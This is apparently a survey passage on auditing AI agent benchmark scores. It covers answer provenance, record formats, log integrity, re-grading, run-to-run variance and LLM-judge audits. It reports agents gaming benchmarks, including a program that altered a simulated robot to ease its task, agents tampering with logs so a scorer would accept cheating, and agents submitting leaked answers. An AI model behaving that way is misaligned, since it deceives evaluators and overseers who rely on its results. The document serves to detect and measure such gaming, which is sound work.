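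Some violations are hard to see even from outside. In a robotics task, the agent had to write a program that made a simulated robot walk, jump and run. The recorded events looked ordinary because the agent had only written and edited its own files. But when the grader ran it, the program changed the robot model to make the task easier. Value tracing could not have found this because no number had been copied. An LLM judge discovered it by reading the submitted code and its editing history.

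The checks on recorded events take under two minutes and need no language model, but the full process costs about $5 to $10 per run. It also works only on tasks adapted to BenchFlow, the evaluation software that BenchShield extends.

### Answers from memory

Tracing can catch a memorized answer if the agent simply writes it down, because the value then has no source in the run. A reviewer may still be unable to tell whether the agent remembered the value or guessed it. Of the 127 flags that appeared only in reasoning, people attributed nine to memory.

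A model can also remember how to get the answer. If it has seen a published solution to a security challenge, it can repeat the attack on the target and get the flag through a real exploit. Milner and colleagues' method would count that as genuine. Their 17 cases of recall or lookup are therefore a minimum for contamination, because they include only runs in which outside knowledge replaced the attack altogether. They found that exposure was about nine times as common, but this doesn't establish that contamination had little effect on the scores.

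Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in *RECLAIM*. All four agents are newer than the papers and may have been trained on the released code. A fix remembered from that code would still count as a reproduction. The risk is lower for the 33 papers whose authors released no code. The agents also did worst on those papers, succeeding in 13 of 132 attempts, but those tasks are harder anyway because the agents have to write the code from scratch.

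Coding tasks leave even less to trace, since the agent writes out the whole patch whether it remembers the fix or works it out. Tasks that the model cannot have seen provide better evidence. Milner and colleagues cite CTFusion, a benchmark built on live security competitions, where agents solved 6.3% of new challenges but 14.4% of those in an older, reused set. The two sets contain different challenges, so some of that gap may come from difficulty.

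## The records a score needs before others can check it

Others can trace an answer, rerun a grader or repeat a run only if the evaluator saved the necessary records. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe spending an afternoon on two reports that named the same model but gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart. The evaluations had used different harnesses, and the version label on the official harness had changed in the meantime. Neither report contained enough information to establish whether the scores were comparable.

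### What to save

| Item | What nobody can do without it |
|---|---|
| Task version and list of tasks | Confirm that two scores cover the same tasks |
| Exact environment image | Check whether the agent's container held leaked answers |
| Harness version, prompt, tools and limits | Separate the model's contribution from the harness's |
| Model settings and run date | Work out which model produced the score |
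| Full trajectory | Find out how the agent got its answer |
| Submitted files with content hashes | Grade the same output again |
| Grader version and output | Tell a change in the agent from a change in the grader |
| Failed and skipped runs | Recompute the score with a different denominator |

Names are often too vague to identify what was run. A container image usually has a tag such as `latest`, which its maintainer can later move to a different image. A digest is a fingerprint of the image's contents, so it always refers to the same image. A digest in the original record would have let outsiders identify and inspect the outdated image behind IQuestLab's inflated score. Model names are vague too, because a provider can quietly point a name like `gpt-4o` at a new model. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore ask for the run date, which readers can compare with the provider's list of changes.

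A content hash is the same kind of fingerprint for a file. *Reward Engine* (2026), a paper on tool-using agents, restored files that agents had delivered earlier, checked their hashes and graded them without rerunning the agents. Matching hashes confirm that the files are the same, but the grading conditions can still differ. The paper warns that later grading, which relied partly on an LLM judge, adds variation of its own.

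What people need depends on what they are checking. In *BTS-AgentBench* (2026), they can recompute a score with only a fixed grader and the saved messages, calls and outputs, but they need the original source data to recompute the reference answers.

### A replayable record of one run

Shao and colleagues keep a folder for each run they audit, with enough detail for another reader to follow every finding back to its evidence:

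| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Benchmark specification | Intended capability, allowed resources, withheld information, scoring rule |
| Tool calls | Command or request, files or web addresses touched, time if available, pointer to the raw log |
| Submitted files | Paths, content hashes, line maps |
| Score | Metric, raw value, grader's message, task identifier |
| Comparison | Source of a score without the shortcut, if one exists |
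| Audit | Judge's prompt and settings, the passages it read, its verdict, results of the validity checks |

The line maps let a judge cite exact lines of the submission in a finding. If the judge cites an event, file or line that isn't in the folder, the software rejects the finding.

Shao and colleagues name three gaps in the evidence that lower the judge's confidence: missing submitted code, cut-off tool output, and log entries showing that a file changed but not how. A run counts as fully misleading only if the saved evidence shows how the exposure led to the score. This rule is a sensible protection against false accusations, but evaluators who save less will tend to have fewer confirmed problems, so a clean audit based on incomplete records is not very reassuring.

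Each folder also covers only one run. If the agent attempted 20 more tasks and crashed, and nobody saved those attempts, a reader can't find out about them from the folders, even if every folder is complete.

### Rollout cards

Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, address this by treating the records behind a score, rather than the score, as the thing that researchers should publish. "Rollout" is another word for a run or its trajectory. A rollout card has four main parts:

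- **The record** holds the evidence from the runs: the task, the environment, every action and tool result, the files, the timing and the final status. A crash or cancellation is an entry in the record, so it doesn't simply vanish.
- **The view** is the part of the record that a particular analysis reads. A leaderboard may need only the final answer and the reference answer, while a safety study needs the tool calls.
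- **The reporting rule** turns the view into a score. It includes the grader, the treatment of crashed runs and the method of averaging.
- **The drops manifest** lists what the analysis used and left out, including filtered runs and merged details. It also notes anything the publisher withheld for privacy or licensing reasons.

If a rule reads each run's reward and final status but ignores how long each action took, the drops manifest lists timing as lost. A researcher who wants to compare speed then knows to go back to the full record.

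A card consists of five logs, an optional folder for large files, and a description file that contains a format version and hashes. The logs cover events, tasks, dependencies between tasks, annotations and changes. The format requires publishers to correct the log of changes by adding an entry, never by editing an old one. Storage is seldom an obstacle. Masters and colleagues' card for 1,980 τ-bench runs takes up about 180 megabytes, although a set of 1,056 runs with much larger files takes up over four gigabytes.

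They tested the idea on records that other researchers had published. In the first experiment, they used four public releases to answer new questions without running any agents. One release came from GAP, a benchmark of whether agents refuse harmful requests. Of 4,855 responses whose text was safe, 1,002 (20.6%) came with a forbidden tool call, and in 997 of those the agent had visibly refused the request. This finding doesn't seem new, because GAP's paper has the subtitle "Text safety does not transfer to tool-call safety". But it shows why a record needs more than the agent's last message.

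The other three releases gave less dramatic results. In MAESTRO, which tests teams of agents, the median failed run used 78,523 tokens, compared with 11,586 for the median successful run. Long searches for mathematical proofs mostly failed. Pruning a crossword solver's search raised its average reward from 0.32 to 0.44 with fewer actions. Masters and colleagues chose these four releases because they included enough detail. Most public releases they looked at contained only final outputs.

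The second experiment held saved outputs fixed and changed the reporting rule:

| Benchmark | What changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | Method of extracting and running answers | 0.6 points |
| GPQA (science questions) | Method of extracting answers | 1.0 point |
| BrowseComp | Rule-based grader or LLM judge | 4.2 points |
| τ-bench | Final database state or list of tool calls | 16.9 points |
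| MLE-bench | Beating the median or winning gold | 20.9 points |

The same archived competition entries score 34.2% if beating the median counts as a pass and 13.3% if only a gold medal does, a gap of 20.9 points. A reader who saw the rule next to the score would be unlikely to confuse the two achievements. The τ-bench result is more troubling because both graders are meant to determine whether the agent did the job, yet switching between them reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

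### How the denominator changes a score

Even a simple pass rate depends on which runs count. Masters and colleagues compared two submissions to SWE-bench Verified that used the same version of GPT-4o, one with the SWE-agent harness and one with a harness called Agentless. SWE-agent produced no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless produced none for four. Masters and colleagues report the gaps between the scores, and pass counts of 116 and 194 reproduce them:

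| | SWE-agent | Agentless | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 116 | 194 | |
| Score over all 500 tasks | 116/500 = 23.2% | 194/500 = 38.8% | 15.6 points |
| Score over submitted patches | 116/450 = 25.8% | 194/496 = 39.1% | 13.3 points |

So 2.3 points of the gap depend on how the evaluator treats missing patches. Counting them as failures is right if the agent gave up, but it seems unfair if the evaluator's server crashed. A reader can decide how to count each missing patch only if the record includes the reason it is missing.

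Leaving tasks with no submitted patch out of the score also invites gaming. An agent that submits a patch only when it is almost certain to pass might submit patches for 100 of the 500 tasks and pass 90. It would score 90% over submitted patches but 18% over all tasks.

Readers rarely get the figures they would need to notice this. Masters and colleagues read the code of 50 widely used evaluation and training repositories, and none of them showed failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score. In 11 cases, the code turned failures into something that could directly change the published number. In another 31, it dropped failures without a visible count, and in nine it logged them somewhere other than beside the score. (These add up to 51 because one repository has two scoring methods that behave differently.)

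Scoring errors can push a result up or down. The `verifiers` library gives a run zero if its scoring function crashes, which looks exactly like a real failure. FastChat, which uses a language model to judge answers, assigns −1 when it cannot read the judge's score and removes those answers before averaging. Inspect AI, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, came closest to good practice because it shows errors on individual tasks by default. If users turn that setting off, it gives no count of errors by type.

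Masters and colleagues chose the repositories for relevance rather than at random, and reading code shows what would happen to a failed run, not how many runs fail. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) reports a case where many did. On τ-bench, the grader runs only when a conversation formally ends. The general-purpose harness on HAL, a public leaderboard, often sent a closing message and stopped without formally ending the conversation, so the grader scored only 51% of that harness's airline runs, and HAL stored the rest as failures. On tasks involving the airline's database, the harness's published accuracy was 0.30, which rose to 0.43 once Liu graded the missing runs. Liu recommends printing the share of graded runs beside every score, which would have made readers suspicious of this one.

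Masters and colleagues also catalogued 37 discrepancies between reporting conventions, of which 22 were in task success, nine in costs or token counts and six in timing. In one, the same LLaMA-65B model scored 63.7 on the MMLU knowledge test with one evaluation program and 48.8 with another. In another, token totals differed by a factor of two between two conventions for counting stored prompt text.

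Their abstract overstates the case by describing all 37 as discrepancies on fixed evidence. By their own classification, only five involve the same output, and one of those, the SWE-agent and Agentless pair, compares patches from different harnesses. The largest gap in task success, 24.6 points, came from changing the prompt, which can change the model's answers as well as how a program scores them. The catalogue is good evidence that scores with the same name can mean different things, but the re-scoring experiment is better evidence of how much reporting alone can matter.

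### What twelve benchmark papers disclosed

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's pilot audit checked how much benchmark papers and their public repositories reveal about an evaluation. It covered eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld, and four that introduced classical benchmarks, in which a model answers fixed questions or writes short programs. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 on five fields:

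| Field | What the auditor looked for | Agent mean | Classical mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, tasks used, grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Version, prompt, tools, stopping rule, environment image | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | Model, sampling method, attempts per task, run date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Counts by category, linked to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
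| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers identified its environment by digest, and none reported what it cost to run the agents. AgentBench scored highest, at 0.70, partly because it counted failures by type in each environment. SWE-bench and GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, each scored only 0.20.

In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's figures, the harness field raises the agent papers' mean, which would fall to 0.36 without it. They suggest instead that the field drags these papers down, since classical benchmarks have no harness to describe. The cost field is less convincing, because the auditor seems to have applied it unevenly. MBPP, a classical benchmark of short Python problems, got full marks for reporting the computing and carbon costs of training. SWE-bench also reported training time, but got zero because it gave no cost for running the models. Still, the gap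 doesn't depend on the cost field, since the means without it are 0.47 for the agent papers and 0.71 for the classical ones.

The exact means don't deserve much weight, because a single auditor scored only twelve papers, once each. For OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor could read only the abstract and the repository. The audit covers the papers that introduced the benchmarks, some of them years old, not the scores that developers publish on them today. Moghadasi and Ghaderi stress that they measured disclosure, not quality, so a careful experiment that disclosed little could score badly.

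They found omissions but no false statements, and concluded that harnesses should automatically write the missing details to a file after each run. Their example patches for two harnesses each add about 30 lines of code.

### Who writes the record

All of this assumes that the record is true. If an agent can edit its own log, the log is no more trustworthy than any other file the agent submits, and hashes don't help if the agent can replace them too. Salunkhe and colleagues' reproduction benchmark had this weakness. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool could overwrite. It proposes letting only the software that runs the agent write to the log, and using storage that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

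Greenblatt (2026), summarising an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reports that agents under evaluation tried to tamper with logs so that the scorer would accept their cheating.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks the protection of records on four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can alter an entry unnoticed. The second level is logs that accept only additions. The third is hash chains, which link each entry to the one before, so changing an entry breaks every later link. The highest is digital signatures, which outsiders can check independently. Only two of the approaches surveyed in the paper offered tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

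These protections stop someone from changing a record later, but they can't make the original entries true. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave a coding harness a hash chain and made it write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed its check all 28 times. The person who submits an agent to a benchmark often supplies the harness too, so keeping the log away from the model doesn't stop the submitter from cheating.

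Harness records can also be incomplete without any intent to deceive. When a model sent several tool calls at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found missing calls in 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with GPT-5.5. The rejected calls never ran, so they couldn't have earned credit directly, but a reviewer counting attempts to cheat would miss any among them.

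Liu found the reverse problem on HAL, where records contained actions the agent had never taken. The τ-bench grader carries out the reference solution in the same environment as the agent, which adds the grader's steps to the agent's list of actions. These steps appeared in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record showed the full correct sequence. Liu proposes labeling each action as the work of the agent, the simulated user or the grader.

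Careful reading often fails to reveal that a record has been altered, so it is a poor substitute for a trustworthy record. Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records and asked models to identify the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Three human readers, judging by majority vote, caught only 37% of the altered records.

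A second record that the harness cannot change worked much better. Dai and colleagues placed a logging program between the harness and the model, and separately recorded which processes started and which files changed. They then compared this second record with the harness's own. Anything missing from the harness's record was an omission, and anything found only there was an invention or an alteration. With the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In 15 of those 84, it correctly found calls that SWE-agent had left out.

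In earlier tests, the rules chosen beforehand flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records from another set of runs. That number fell to one only after the researchers had seen the records and added exceptions. Changes to a run's last tool output also remain hard to detect. That output never goes back to the model, so the second record shows only whether the process reported success or failure, not what it printed.

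The second record still depends on whoever runs the evaluation, and they could rewrite both records. For the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, Dai and colleagues also obtained the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched their log exactly. Other evaluators could offer outsiders the same check if the model provider keeps copies and will release them.

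## Replaying the grading and repeating the run

People may call a benchmark score reproducible after selecting the same tasks again, rebuilding the same reference answers, re-grading the saved output or running the agent again. *BTS-AgentBench*, a program that turns building sensor logs into agent tasks, treats the first three, which don't require a new run, as separate kinds of replay.

| Operation | What a match shows | What it cannot detect |
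|---|---|---|
| Selecting the tasks again | The published tasks follow from the stated rules | Rules that produce an unfair sample |
| Rebuilding the reference answers | The answers follow from the source data | Errors in the source data |
| Re-grading saved output | The recorded score follows from that output | A faulty grader or a dishonest route to the output |
| Running the agent again | The agent can get the result more than once | A shortcut that works every time |

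### Rebuilding the tasks and their answers

In one BTS-AgentBench task, a simulated user asks for an air pressure reading in one zone of a building without giving a time. When the agent asks for the time, the user requests the reading nearest to 07:03. The correct answer is 12.9457, which the sensor recorded 23.64 seconds after 07:03. Every answer of this kind is calculated from the logs, so other people can recompute it.

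The logs could supply millions of tasks. For example, they allow almost six million comparisons between two pieces of equipment, of which the benchmark keeps 60. The designers fixed the selection rules before they evaluated any model. Repeating the selection can show that they followed those rules and did not swap in tasks that suited a particular model. The released script seems to be a weaker test, though, because it only checks that each of the 532 chosen tasks appears exactly once among the regenerated candidates. It also does not check the catalogue that links each sensor to a piece of equipment, so it would not detect a wrong link.

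To check the answers, the designers rebuilt the whole benchmark twice from the raw logs, and both versions matched the released files byte for byte. This rules out hand-edited answers, but a bug in the program would produce the same wrong answer each time. For stronger evidence that the answers were right, they wrote a separate program that read the raw data without using the original calculation code. It checked 261 results across all 89 test tasks, including averages, comparisons and nearest readings, and found no mismatch.

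Few benchmarks can offer this kind of check, because it requires answers that a program can calculate. VEX-Bench labels depend on the annotators' judgement, so a program can't recompute them. The closest equivalent would be to have new annotators label the same cases.

### Grading the saved output again

Re-grading is more widely practical, since it needs only the grader and what the agent left behind. Sediqin and colleagues re-graded the saved runs from Agents' Last Exam in three steps:

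1. **Recover the grader's checks.** Software scans all the grading code for checks that force the score to zero when they fail. An LLM judge sorts them, by a majority of three votes, into checks on the work itself, checks on a required method, and checks on packaging, such as a missing field in a file.
2. **Run the grader on the saved output.** The software notes which checks fail. The most serious failure determines the verdict, so a wrong answer can't pass for a formatting slip.
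3. **Compare the result with the recorded score.** The two agree, they disagree, or the software cannot reach a verdict offline.

The LLM's labels help explain a failure, but the LLM never assigns a score. The labels also cover failures that have little to do with the agent's ability, such as saving the right values in `result.csv` when the grader expects `results.csv`. Sediqin and colleagues would upgrade such a result if the prompt never specified the filename and the agent had made no false claim about its work. They upgraded no results, because none of the candidates for an upgrade had the right values.

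The results for the 97 tasks with graders that run offline need careful reading:

| Model | Confirmed | Partial score, not a full pass | Recorded pass, failed on re-grading | Recorded failure, passed on re-grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56 | 34 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 | 33 | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61 | 25 | 8 | 1 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 50 | 37 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50 | 36 | 9 | 2 |

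Sediqin and colleagues count 210 contradictions, but 165 of them involve partial scores. The benchmark gives credit in proportion to the work done, so an agent might earn 0.7 for an incomplete job. If the re-grade also gives 0.7, the two gradings agree, but they still list the run as a contradiction because they accept only a full pass as verified. It would therefore be wrong to cite all 210 as grading errors.

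The more serious disagreements are the 2 to 9 recorded passes per model that failed on re-grading, 36 of 102 in total. (The tracing results covered 93 passes because the two checks treat scores near the pass mark slightly differently, so a few of the 36 may be borderline cases.) The grader always gave the same verdict when run five times on the same output, so randomness in the grader can't explain these failures. Files that the benchmark failed to save, or differences between the original and offline grading environments, could explain some of them. A mismatch is therefore a good reason to investigate a pass, but it doesn't establish which grading was wrong.

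Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives no partial credit, which makes its results easier to interpret. Re-grading them changed 16 of 172 recorded passes to failures and no recorded failures to passes.

### Runs that nobody graded

Re-grading can also recover credit that an agent earned but never received. HAL's airline leaderboard had stored some runs as failures without grading them. Liu graded these runs by replaying the agent's actions in the benchmark's environment and applying the original scoring rule to the result.

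The missing grades had distorted a comparison between two harnesses. Nine models had run with both HAL's general-purpose harness and Tool-Calling, which was written for this benchmark. On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, the published results put the general-purpose harness 13 points behind, which could have misled readers into thinking that a general-purpose agent's flexibility greatly reduces its performance. The grader had scored 98% of the Tool-Calling runs but only about half of the others. Once Liu graded them all, the two harnesses tied overall.

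Some of the recovered credit does not reflect skill. Most of it comes from tasks where the correct solution only reads the database, so an agent can pass by leaving the data unchanged, as the idle agent on τ-bench did. On tasks that require a change to the database, the general-purpose harness's score rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. Those gains are more convincing because the agent had made the required change in all 23 of the runs that now passed.

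Liu also found that HAL had counted some costs twice. The harness logged the same model call in two nested layers of software and added both entries to the total. Costs were exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. The leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline* listed a run of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98, when the logged calls had cost $74.99. Either price is plausible for 50 tasks, so readers had no reason to suspect an error. Because the error doubled the costs of some agents but not others, it also distorted comparisons between them.

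HAL's maintainers reproduced Liu's findings within five weeks and added warnings to the leaderboard. The published numbers have stayed the same, and anyone who copied them earlier won't have seen the warnings.

### A re-grade can be wrong too

Saved runs often outlast the grader that scored them. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, provides a command for re-grading old runs with newer code, and Liu tested it on three sets of tasks:

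| Tasks | What had changed | Effect of re-grading |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | The maintainers had announced fixes to the grader | One model moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth |
| Airline | New success criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | 77 of 800 results flipped, and scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points |
| Telecom | The re-grading command rebuilt the wrong environment | Four scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

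The banking re-grade was a correct and well-documented improvement, but it changed the ranking. The maintainers had listed the airline changes without warning that old and new scores were no longer comparable. An old score and a re-graded one are results from two different tests.

The telecom error came from a check on the agent's name. In some runs, the agent worked alone and had the customer's tools as well as its own. The command identified these runs by looking for one agent name, but four files used a closely related agent with a different name. For those files, the command rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, so every replayed action that used one failed. The grader then compared the reference result with an environment in which many of the agent's actions had never taken effect. One score fell from 0.99 to 0.17, while another file, whose agent had the expected name,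 kept its original score. The command printed a warning for each failed action but still reported a score.

Someone who trusted that re-grade would have thought that four sound scores were hugely inflated. Liu concludes that re-grading is a new measurement and can introduce its own errors. Liu recommends naming the exact grader version with every score and publishing a list of the tasks whose results changed. The re-grading command should also stop with an error if too many replayed actions return something different from what the agent originally saw, which would probably have caught the telecom error.

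Leaving old scores unchanged after correcting a grader also causes problems. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026) examines a safety leaderboard for AI models that control robots. The leaderboard's maintainers had corrected a fault in the grader but had not re-scored 26 of the 30 entries, and they had labelled the correction as one that would not affect existing users. The paper recommends saving the result of each condition in every run, so that people can apply a corrected grader without repeating the runs.

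Re-grading isn't enough if the task has changed, because the agent might have acted differently under the new conditions. Terminal-Bench now changes the first number of its version, as from 3 to 4, when evaluators have to run the agents again. It moved to version 4.0 because it changed the computing resources available to agents and removed tasks that had become too easy.

### How much a single run can vary

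Even a perfect re-grade concerns one run, and the same agent may do better or worse on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 runs in total. (Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words.)

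The gap between a combination's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. A developer could therefore inflate a score by running the benchmark several times and publishing the best result, even if the agent never cheats. One combination averaged 23.9% over its ten runs, but its best run reached 26.4%.

Setting the temperature to zero should make a model choose the most likely word every time, but the runs still differed. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, can change which word the model chooses, and it then continues from a different text. Bjarnason and colleagues compared two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on a Django task at temperature zero. The first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) were the same, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". One agent searched a single file and put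 its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and solved the task.

To tell a real improvement from this kind of noise, an evaluator has to run both agents several times. The figures that Bjarnason and colleagues give fit the standard formula for comparing two averages:

n ≈ 15.7 × (σ / d)²

Here n is the number of full benchmark runs each agent needs, σ is the standard deviation between runs, and d is the difference the evaluator wants to detect. The factor of 15.7 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With their typical σ of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes 9 runs of each agent, and a one-point difference takes 36.

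Smaller benchmarks tend to be noisier still. Each row of HAL's airline leaderboard comes from a single run of 50 tasks, so one lucky pass adds two points. Some agents score fairly consistently even on 50 tasks. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort five times on 50 OSWorld tasks, and it averaged 90.8%, plus or minus 1.8 points.

An agent can get nearly the same total in two runs while passing different tasks. *ReFold* (2026) reports running seven agent configurations twice on the same 50 tasks. For six of them, the total number of passes changed by only one to three, but two to seven tasks went from pass to fail and a similar number went from fail to pass. The seventh went from 17 passes to 25 with no change to its setup.

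Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, repeated a single task far more often than other studies did. Six pairings of agent and model each made 52 attempts to improve a program that predicts late flights. The score was the chance that the program would rank a late flight above a punctual one. Re-running a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002. Scores from the same pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, roughly 50 times as large, so almost all the variation came from the agents' work rather than from the scoring.

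That variation was also larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculate that comparing three attempts each would put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Three repeats are much better than one, but would have been far too few to rank these agents.

### Passing once and passing every time

Anyone who plans to rely on an agent needs to know how often it will succeed at the same task. If it passes with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that it passes k times in a row is

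p^k

GPT-5.6 Sol had a recorded score of 1 on one task. When Sediqin and colleagues repeated the run five times, the scores were 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0. The estimated chance of a pass, p, is therefore 3/5, or 0.6. The chance of two passes in a row is 0.6² = 0.36, and the chance of five in a row is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08.

A benchmark's overall score doesn't show how consistently an agent passes each task. Suppose two agents both average 60% on ten tasks. One always passes the same six, so it passes 60% of the tasks five times in a row. The other has a 60% chance of passing each task on any run, so it would be expected to pass only about 8% of them five times in a row. Only the first agent would suit work that has to succeed every time.

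With only a few runs, p^k tends to be slightly too high. Bjarnason and colleagues instead calculate the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run passed. If c of the m runs passed, that share is C(c, k) / C(m, k), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from m. For the GPT-5.6 Sol task, three of the ten possible pairs contain two passes, which gives 0.30 instead of 0.36.

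The difference between passing sometimes and passing reliably can be large. In one combination that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. With five attempts at each task, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. A report could honestly give any of these figures, so it has to state which one it uses and how many attempts the agent had.

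Sediqin and colleagues ran 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam five times with each of their five models. They left out runs that failed for outside reasons, such as a dead sandbox, and called a task unstable if its remaining runs did not all fall in the same score band (pass, partial or fail). The share of unstable tasks ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The Sonnet figure shows how uncertain these estimates are. In a separate set of repeats covering 87 tasks, only 25.3% were unstable. The 50 tasks were a random selection from those 87, so about 13 should have been unstable, but 23 were unstable in the new repeats. Five runs are too few to settle whether a task is stable, because an agent with a 90% chance of passing will pass all five 59% of the time, making the task look stable.

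On Terminal-Bench, 68 of 180 recorded passes (38%) were unstable, making instability the most common reason to doubt a pass there. For Claude Opus 5.5, an unstable pass held up in about 2.7 of the five runs on average.

Sediqin and colleagues say that the recorded pass is usually the agent's better run. This is true partly because a pass can only stay the same or get worse when the run is repeated. Recorded failures can only stay the same or improve, and on Agents' Last Exam the two effects nearly cancelled out. The average score over all tasks rose by at most 0.03 for any model. Instability therefore matters more to someone who relies on a particular pass than to someone who wants a rough idea of an agent's overall score.

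The definition of stability also has a gap, since it requires the repeats to agree with each other but not with the recorded score. Gemini 3.6 Flash had a recorded score of 1.0 on one task, but all five repeats scored zero. The task counted as stable, and the original pass went through all four of the Trust Layer's checks. Sediqin and colleagues separately reported 16 stable results that differed from the recorded band, including four recorded passes. A stricter rule would also require the repeats to reproduce the recorded result.

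### When the environment changes

A repeat run tests the agent only if the task has stayed the same, which nobody can guarantee on the live web. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of a sample of tasks from the web benchmark Mind2Web had expired within a year. *RMSWeb* (2026) leaves out 55 of the 643 tasks in WebVoyager, another web benchmark, because they were out of date and could not be fixed by changing their dates.

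A website can also change in ways that leave the task possible but alter the result. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) lists the agent's location, the time of day and temporary changes on the server as reasons two runs may differ. *TimeWarp* (2026) points out that if the facts on a page change, the stored reference answer becomes wrong. An agent that reads the page correctly will then fail. Re-grading its saved answer against the old reference would repeat the error, and grading an old answer against a new reference could be just as unfair.

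*RMSWeb* deals with this by running all the models in the same period, which makes the comparison fairer but does not let anyone reproduce the scores a year later. Freezing the software helps only if the task does not need the internet. Terminal-Bench 2.0 used fixed container images, yet its maintainers still had to repair tasks whose outside dependencies had changed.

### Mistakes and shortcuts that repeat

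Re-grading with the same grader reproduces its mistakes. The idle agent on τ-bench would still score 38% each time, and a correct SWE-bench patch would still fail if its function name differed from the one in the hidden tests. Agreement between the original and repeated scores would show only that the evaluator had applied the grading rule consistently.

Running the agent again does not expose a shortcut that is still available. An agent that finds a fix in the repository's history can find it again on the next run, and may do so more reliably than it could write the fix itself. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol had the most stable results of the five models and also the highest rate of gaming. Stable results do not always go with gaming, though, since Claude Opus 5 was nearly as stable and had the lowest rate.

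Repeating runs can make gaming a bigger problem if the evaluator keeps only the best result. In the flight-delay study, the rules limited which data agents could train on. Only 10 of the 312 runs broke the data rules, but they included the seven highest scores. The best score was 0.8293 with those runs and 0.7695 without them. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka therefore recommend rejecting runs that broke the rules before choosing the best one.

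Sediqin and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how many doubtful passes survive both re-grading and repetition. They had five repeats for 84 recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam. Of these, 34 passed again on re-grading and had stable repeats. The checks on where the answers came from and on what the agent claimed to have done then rejected 15 of the 34. Some of the 15 may be runs with no answer values to trace rather than cases of gaming. Seven of the 15 came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had only nine passes among the 34.

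## Reading trajectories to find gaming and measure inflation

Re-grading and repeat runs don't expose a shortcut that works every time, so an auditor has to read the agent's trajectory to find it. Few auditors can read every trajectory by hand, because a benchmark may produce thousands of them and a single one can run to several megabytes, mostly tool output and failed attempts. Language models now do much of this reading. The published rates of gaming depend heavily on how well the models do it and on what the auditors asked them to count.

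### From a trajectory to a finding

Shao and colleagues call their audit method HackDetect. It works only on saved runs, and it never executes the agent's code or changes a score. It has four steps:

1. **Rebuild the task's rules.** The audit starts from what the task is meant to measure, what the agent may use, what should stay hidden and how the grader awards credit.
2. **Select candidate evidence.** A filter picks out events that might matter, such as a read from a private folder or an unusual score. It picks generously and draws no conclusions.
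3. **Put each candidate to an LLM judge.** The judge, GPT-5.5 by default, decides whether the benchmark exposed something, whether the agent used it and whether the grader gave credit for the result. It can open passages of the saved files, but it cannot run commands or go online.
4. **Check the verdict against the record.** Every citation must point to something in the saved run. To call a score misleading, the judge must show the agent's contact with the exposure in the trajectory, its effect in the submission and the credit in the grader's output. (If the fault lies entirely in the grader, only the unearned credit has to be there.)

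One AutoLab task asks for a sorting network for 16 inputs, which is a fixed list of comparisons that puts any 16 numbers in order. Networks with fewer comparisons score better. The task's metadata mentions the best known network, which has 60 comparisons and a public design. The agent submitted that network, showed no sign of having searched for one, and got full marks. All three links are present, so the judge marked the score as misleading. That verdict is fair only because the task claims to measure search, since an engineer who just needed a sorting network would be right to use the published one.

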